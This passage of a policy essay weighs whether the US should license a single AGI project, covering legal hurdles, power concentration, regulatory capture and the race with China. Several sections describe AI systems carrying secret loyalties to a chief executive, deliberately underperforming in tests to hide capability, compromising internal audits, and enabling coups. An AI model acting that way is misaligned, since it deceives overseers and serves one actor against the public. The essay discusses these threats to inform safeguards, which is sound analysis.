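
The government would first have difficulty finding a law that allowed it to close a project. Export controls can apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, because the law treats showing them controlled technology as an export. Americans lost access to Fable 5 under the directive only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign nationals. A developer that checked citizenship could have kept serving Americans, and an AGI project that lost the safety review could perhaps continue training with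 an all-American staff. Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide the authority to close a project either, since it expressly authorises no licensing.

Courts would probably require a clear statute before letting an agency choose the only company that may build AGI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and this choice would surely qualify. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies, so an agency could not rely on its own generous reading of an old law.

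If Congress did pass such a statute, a losing developer could argue that it violated the right to free speech. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to refuse broadcasting licences in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), partly because frequencies are scarce. AGI projects lack that natural scarcity, so the government would need another justification.

It is unclear how far the First Amendment protects an AI model. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court panel treated an encryption program's source code as speech and struck down the export licensing rules for it, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no guarantee of prompt review in court. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, then never decided it. Programmers read and write source code to express ideas, but a trained model's weights are billions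 of numbers that nobody reads, so a court could well protect them less, or not at all. Training a model also takes a data centre, which the government can regulate for many reasons unrelated to speech.

A national security justification would help the government in court. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted the security concern and found that the law didn't restrict more speech than necessary. An AGI authority could probably use similar reasoning to exclude an unsafe developer. Excluding a second developer that met every safety standard would be harder to justify, because the argument would rest largely on the models of racing discussed earlier, which give conflicting results.

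Due process would limit how the authority reached its decision. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell wind farms near an American naval site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the case involved national security. Anthropic received much less before it had to switch off Fable 5. A company with an existing AGI project would have a strong claim to similar treatment, because the authority would be taking away an existing business, while a newcomer applying to start a project would have a weaker claim. The *Ashbacker* ruling on radio licences would also support a joint hearing for all applicants, but it rested on a statute, and Congress could write a different one.

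Finally, the loser would need a court that could hear its case. Judges can normally overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, which is how Bechtel defeated the FCC's formula. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from that review, leaving companies mainly with constitutional claims. An informal request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge because there is no order to overturn. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that a state commission couldn't suppress books by sending distributors "advice" backed by threats of prosecution. A developer could cite that precedent, but it would have to sue a government whose approval it needed for its next model.

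Speed may be the most serious practical limit. Even though Congress sent challenges to the TikTok law straight to a federal appeals court, the Supreme Court didn't rule until almost nine months after the president signed the law. If a court let the winning AGI project continue during the case, that project might finish before the losing project won its challenge. If the court suspended the award, either all the projects would keep racing or all would have to stop, and Congress would need to decide in advance which it preferred.

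## Concentration of power and rivalry abroad when one project is chosen

There would be reasons not to license a single AGI project even if Congress and the courts let an authority do so. The winning company would have no equal at home, and a few officials would have decided who builds a technology that affects everybody. Governments outside the authority's jurisdiction might also hurry to catch up.

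### Hadshar and Davidson's analysis

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these dangers in the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They ask what would happen if Western AGI development, which in practice means American development, were centralised in one project, either because the existing projects merged or because the government closed all but the leader. An exclusive licence would have much the same effect, except that the safest project would survive instead of the most advanced. Hadshar and Davidson don't count it as centralisation if a central body only approves large training runs at several companies.

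A sole project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation might slow several companies down without closing any. Competition can also help safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The record since then is mixed. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models but also weakened their pledges to pause.

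The effect on security is harder to predict. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it is also a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. If spies had a 40% chance of stealing a sole project's model weights, three independent projects would be equally secure overall only if each kept its own risk down to about 16%. That would be hard to achieve, and critics of the paper add that companies differ in how much they care about security, so a thief can pick the weakest. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. They expect centralisation to do more to keep weights from terrorists than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would want a centralised project's models even more.

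They are more certain that a single project would concentrate power, though not about how much. For that reason, their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, and they think nobody should be confident that it would be good. They list several ways this could be wrong. The government might be unable to secure several projects or restrain a race between them, China might lack the chips to respond, or somebody might design a single project with effective checks. The danger from AI that escapes human control might also outweigh the danger from people who control it. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and say they haven't modelled the trade-off.

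That last point may matter most. In the worked example, running all five projects carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, and running only the winner, chosen with ρ at 0.5, carries about 4%. Closing the other four would be a mistake only if concentrated power added more than about 24 percentage points of equally bad risk. If every project were five times safer, the two figures would be about 6% and just under 1%, and 5 points would be enough. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether to choose a single project because they disagree about how dangerous each project is.

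### What the chosen project could do

Rival developers can recognise a hidden fault or an abuse of power, and they gain by exposing it. A sole licensee would have no such rivals. Outside auditors would have weaker AI than the project they were auditing, and the project's own AI would be an unreliable source of evidence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems used for internal audits might be compromised.

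The project would also have less reason to sell its best models. Anthropic releases a new model partly because customers would otherwise go to OpenAI or Google. A sole licensee could keep its strongest system to itself for a year, or sell it only to its allies. Everyone else, including newspapers, opposition parties and other companies, would then be weaker relative to those with access.

The chosen project would probably have closer ties to government too. As Hadshar and Davidson point out, there is only one president, and a White House can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain access to the state's resources, and the state would come to depend on it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent providers, so that one flaw can't affect every system at once. With only one licensee, armed forces couldn't do this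 for the most capable systems.

In the worst case, a few people use AI to seize control of the country. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing those people with systems that obey one leader. A small group could also take power using AI that nobody else has, for instance by hacking into military robots or designing new weapons without human engineers who might reveal the plan. The argument doesn't require AI to escape control, since a system that does exactly what its owner wants is more useful for a coup than an unreliable one.

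Under a review that scores only the risk of accidents, the winner could be the company whose models most faithfully follow the chief executive's instructions, including instructions nobody should follow. An authority would have to separately score how far each company limits its own leaders.

A secret loyalty would be especially hard for such a review to find. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Davidson and colleagues describe how one might spread. A chief executive tells the company's AI researchers, which are themselves AI systems, to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it, and eventually the army buys a descendant. The loyal systems could also hide how capable they were by deliberately doing badly in tests.

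In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of human technical work. Research has since advanced a little. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open models that testers miss if they see only the model's answers. These demonstrations are far from a system that plots for years on someone's behalf, but they suggest that an authority should insist on seeing the training data and the model's internals. A project can also divide the work so that no team controls every stage of training, have several people review the code, and store digital fingerprints of finished models in several places to reveal tampering. All of these measures depend on enough people still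 being involved in the work.

Power could also concentrate without a coup. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that more gradual processes could leave a small group in effective control of political and economic decisions. A sole licensee might gain such control legally by slowly becoming indispensable to every ministry and large company.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that, if AI improves itself quickly enough, the first AGI project might gain enough of an advantage to become in effect a world government. A private company is the least likely kind of project to do so, because its government has more physical power and can take it over. The paper nevertheless favours a project led by several democratic governments, since corporate boards were not designed to hold political power. Davidson and colleagues prefer public-private partnerships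 to nationalisation because they worry mainly about a coup at home, and a company that stays separate from the government is a useful check on it.

### The power of the body that chooses

The selecting authority would be powerful even if the winning company behaved perfectly, because AGI developers would have the same reason to please it that broadcasters had to please the FCC. The price cuts that coincided with drug-review vouchers suggest that vague criteria would make this power easier to abuse. In June 2026, officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently without publishing any criteria.

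The value of the licence gives applicants a reason to spend money on officials instead of safety. A standard model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how much. Suppose n companies lobby for a licence worth V, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the lobbying. Each then does best by spending

V × (n − 1)/n².

With five companies and a licence worth $100 billion, the model predicts that each company would spend $16 billion on lobbying, or $80 billion in total. If the best-ranked company instead won a contract worth an extra $1 billion, while the rest carried on, the total would be $0.8 billion. Real companies spend far less on lobbying than this, partly because bribery is illegal and there is only so much a lobbyist can usefully do, but the comparison between the two prizes is still informative. Under a threshold review, companies could still lobby together for a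 lower standard, but one company's success wouldn't require another's closure.

Regulatory capture could get worse after the award. A regulator that oversees only one company has no others to compare it with, gets most of its information from that company, hires its former employees, and may lose staff to it. The regulator's reputation is also at stake, because inspectors who report a serious fault a year later are reporting that their own agency chose badly and closed four other projects needlessly. The authority could reduce this conflict by giving the inspections to an agency that had no part in the choice.

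Politicians as well as companies can capture the selection process. A president who wanted a loyal AI developer could pressure the selecting authority to choose one, and would then control both the authority and the project. Davidson and colleagues note that a leading project might lobby for restrictions on its competitors, with national security as a plausible excuse. An exclusive licence would already impose the strongest such restriction, so the company would only have to influence who received it.

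Controlling the company and controlling the authority that selects it can also require opposite measures. To restrain a company with the best AI in the country, the authority needs strong powers of inspection and the right to stop work. But the stronger those powers are, the more useful they are to a politician who captures the authority.

### The case for one project anyway

Critics of Hadshar and Davidson argue that their paper leaves out the consideration that matters most in the worked example, which is that each additional project adds another chance of disaster even if nobody is racing. They compare building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. They would prefer a single careful process that inspects each system and uses any safe one to make building the next safer.

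Their argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If one company builds a safe AGI and another builds a dangerous one three months later, the safe system may not be able to protect people from the dangerous one. An engineered disease, for example, may spread faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. If defence is easier, several good systems might contain one bad one, and having more projects could even be safer than depending on one.

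Defenders of keeping several projects also point out that one good developer could help all the others, because it might find and share a reliable way to control AI or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads models to scheme against people. More projects mean more chances of such a discovery. This argument is plausible for evidence of danger, which a company loses little by publishing, but less convincing for methods with commercial value. The authority could also require the sole winner to hire the closed projects' safety researchers. At the current level of AI, the chance that one developer finds something useful probably matters more than the chance that one ends civilisation, but that could change quickly as systems improve.

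The critics also argue that regulation strict enough to prevent a race would itself concentrate power, because a regulator would have to decide who could train which models, when and how. Hadshar and Davidson can reply that several companies would still own separate models, so a rival could expose wrongdoing, but their preferred alternative would also need a powerful regulator.

Leaving the race alone might not keep power dispersed either. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier projects to shrink because training costs are rising and a leader that uses AI to do its research might pull away from everyone else. They cite an estimate that, once AI fully automates AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' progress in four months. A four-month lead would then be as large as the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a much weaker model from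 about three years earlier. The leading company could use its advantage to buy more chips or sabotage its competitors. If the race would end in a monopoly anyway, an exclusive licence at least lets a public body choose the monopolist and attach conditions.

That outcome is possible but far from certain. Hadshar and Davidson argue that high costs favour a few projects, not necessarily one, because two companies can both make a profit if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. By April 2025, only three developers had held the top score on a well-known test of scientific reasoning. The same three lead today, and none has pulled away from the other two since. A government could also limit the leader's advantage without closing any project, for example by making the leader offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

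### Whether a single project slows or speeds a foreign rival

An American authority can't close a Chinese project, so how long the American winner could safely pause depends on its lead over Chinese developers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

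The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller when measured in test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put it at 6% in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%. Stanford HAI also concluded this spring that the gap between the two countries' best models had almost closed.

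Small differences in score can be misleading when models are near the top of a test. A model that scores 94% makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 97%. The gap also depends on the task. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's July model well below the newest frontier models at hacking. Moonshot also trails the American leaders by a wide margin on the broader Artificial Analysis index. The most capable American systems seem better described as several months ahead.

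However, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that the present lead isn't enough to determine how long an American pause could last. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and part comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If American progress stopped, Chinese developers would have fewer new answers to learn from.

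There is good evidence that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that better defences against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. Since 19 November, an American rule has also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

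If the American lead is g months and Chinese developers advance at a fraction h of their usual speed during an American pause, the lead lasts g/h months. With a seven-month lead, the winner could pause for seven months if China kept its full speed, or fourteen if China slowed to half. Half speed is conceivable given Moonshot's forecast, although the time between releases is only a rough guide to progress. If spies stole the winner's weights, the lead could disappear at once.

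If the authority gave the losing projects' chips to the winner, the winner might extend its lead over Chinese developers and then have more time to pause. It might not need all the chips, because the United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022, and even a fifth of the American share would exceed China's. If the winner sold less access to its models, Chinese developers would also have less to copy, but the public would lose that access too.

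On the other hand, Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond by speeding up, and perhaps by merging its own projects. The Chinese government might even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A single American project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and it would lose the new ideas that come from competition. If politicians had justified the licence as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to accept a pause at the dangerous moment. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if a project might dominate the world, countries outside it could steal its models, cut safety corners to catch up, or attack it. Forethought's Intelsat-style plan includes a promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty, which might discourage this, but such a promise is hard to believe if the side making it may soon be much stronger.

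China may be able to speed up more than its present position suggests. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, including a food-delivery firm that trained one entirely on Chinese chips. If one or two of them fail, China still has many others, whereas a failure at the only American licensee could stop American progress altogether. Gul also writes that China has focused more on practical uses of AI than on building AGI. Beijing might change its focus if the United States named an official AGI champion.

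So the effect on China could go either way, depending on details such as whether the winner pooled the losers' chips and how well it guarded its models. A licence issued with an offer to pause if China did would be less provocative than one issued with a promise of victory. Rivalry also affects how carefully governments choose. In a fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the United States merges all its AI development into one project because it fears China will soon overtake it. A government in such a hurry would have little time for a comparative safety review.

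### Safeguards and what they cost

A second licence would preserve a rival with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and it would give the armed forces a second supplier. In the worked example, it also raises the risk of catastrophe from about 4% to 9%, so it is worth having only if it lowers the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by more than about 5 percentage points. Somebody should prefer one licence if they put that chance at 3%, but two if they put it at 15% and think a competitor would halve it. The second company would have to keep up, because a distant runner-up couldn't check the leader's systems. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best, after adjusting for better algorithms. That would narrow the gap between the companies, but it would also put dangerous models in more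 places and bring back some of the pressure to race.

Short terms for the chosen project would limit how long a bad choice lasted. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends an explicitly temporary arrangement for a multinational project, as Intelsat had, because people should be able to design a better one later with AI's help. But a winner facing renewal has less freedom to stop and fix problems, and the lobbying starts again each time. Short terms might also fail when they are most needed. If three years of progress can happen in four months, the company could be too powerful for anyone to take away its licence by the time a one-year term ends.

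The authority could also let the winner train and safety-test models but not sell them, while several other companies adapt the models and compete for customers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest this as one way to limit a central project's power. It would stop the winner from charging monopoly prices, using its profits to influence politics or deciding which businesses got access. But adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, so the authority would have to inspect the sellers as well as the winner, and would lose some of the benefit of watching only one company. The winner would also still see each new model first, and if it built in a secret loyalty, every seller might pass that loyalty on to its customers.

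Shared access would reduce that advantage. Davidson and colleagues would set access according to how dangerous each use is. They would give hacking tools first to people who defend critical systems, AI research tools to employees and auditors, and help with strategy to most people. In the few cases where strategic help was too dangerous to release publicly, all political parties and some foreign governments would still get it. Sharing protects people from a group with exclusive use of the best AI, but each extra user could misuse, leak or distil a model. Wide sharing would therefore reduce the lead that lets the winner pause. Letting auditors and legislators use the models on secure government computers would reduce that lead less than public release would.

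To limit the selector's power, Congress could divide the choice among separate bodies. Suppose three bodies each had a 20% chance of capture by the same applicant, independently of the others. The applicant would then control a majority vote about 10% of the time, but all three bodies less than 1% of the time, so requiring unanimity would be safer against capture. The chances would hardly be independent if one president appointed the heads of all three, so it would help to include members chosen by Congress or allied governments. Dividing the choice would also cause delay and compromise on safety, because each body could hold out for a project it liked for reasons other than safety. Since an emergency shouldn't have to wait for three agreements, Congress could require unanimity to award the licence but let any one body order a brief halt, at the risk that a captured body would use halts to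 harass the winner.

Court review would let a losing applicant challenge favouritism and force the authority to explain its choice. Judges could tell whether the authority had followed its own rules, but they would have trouble judging technical claims about safety and could do little about a secret loyalty. The main drawback is delay. Suppose the 28% risk from five projects is spread evenly over three years. If all five kept running through a nine-month case, about as long as the TikTok litigation took, the risk during those months would be about 8%. That is more than three times what a review with ρ at 0.5 gains over a lottery. Congress could instead freeze frontier training at every applicant until the court ruled, but the freeze would then last nine months, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven.
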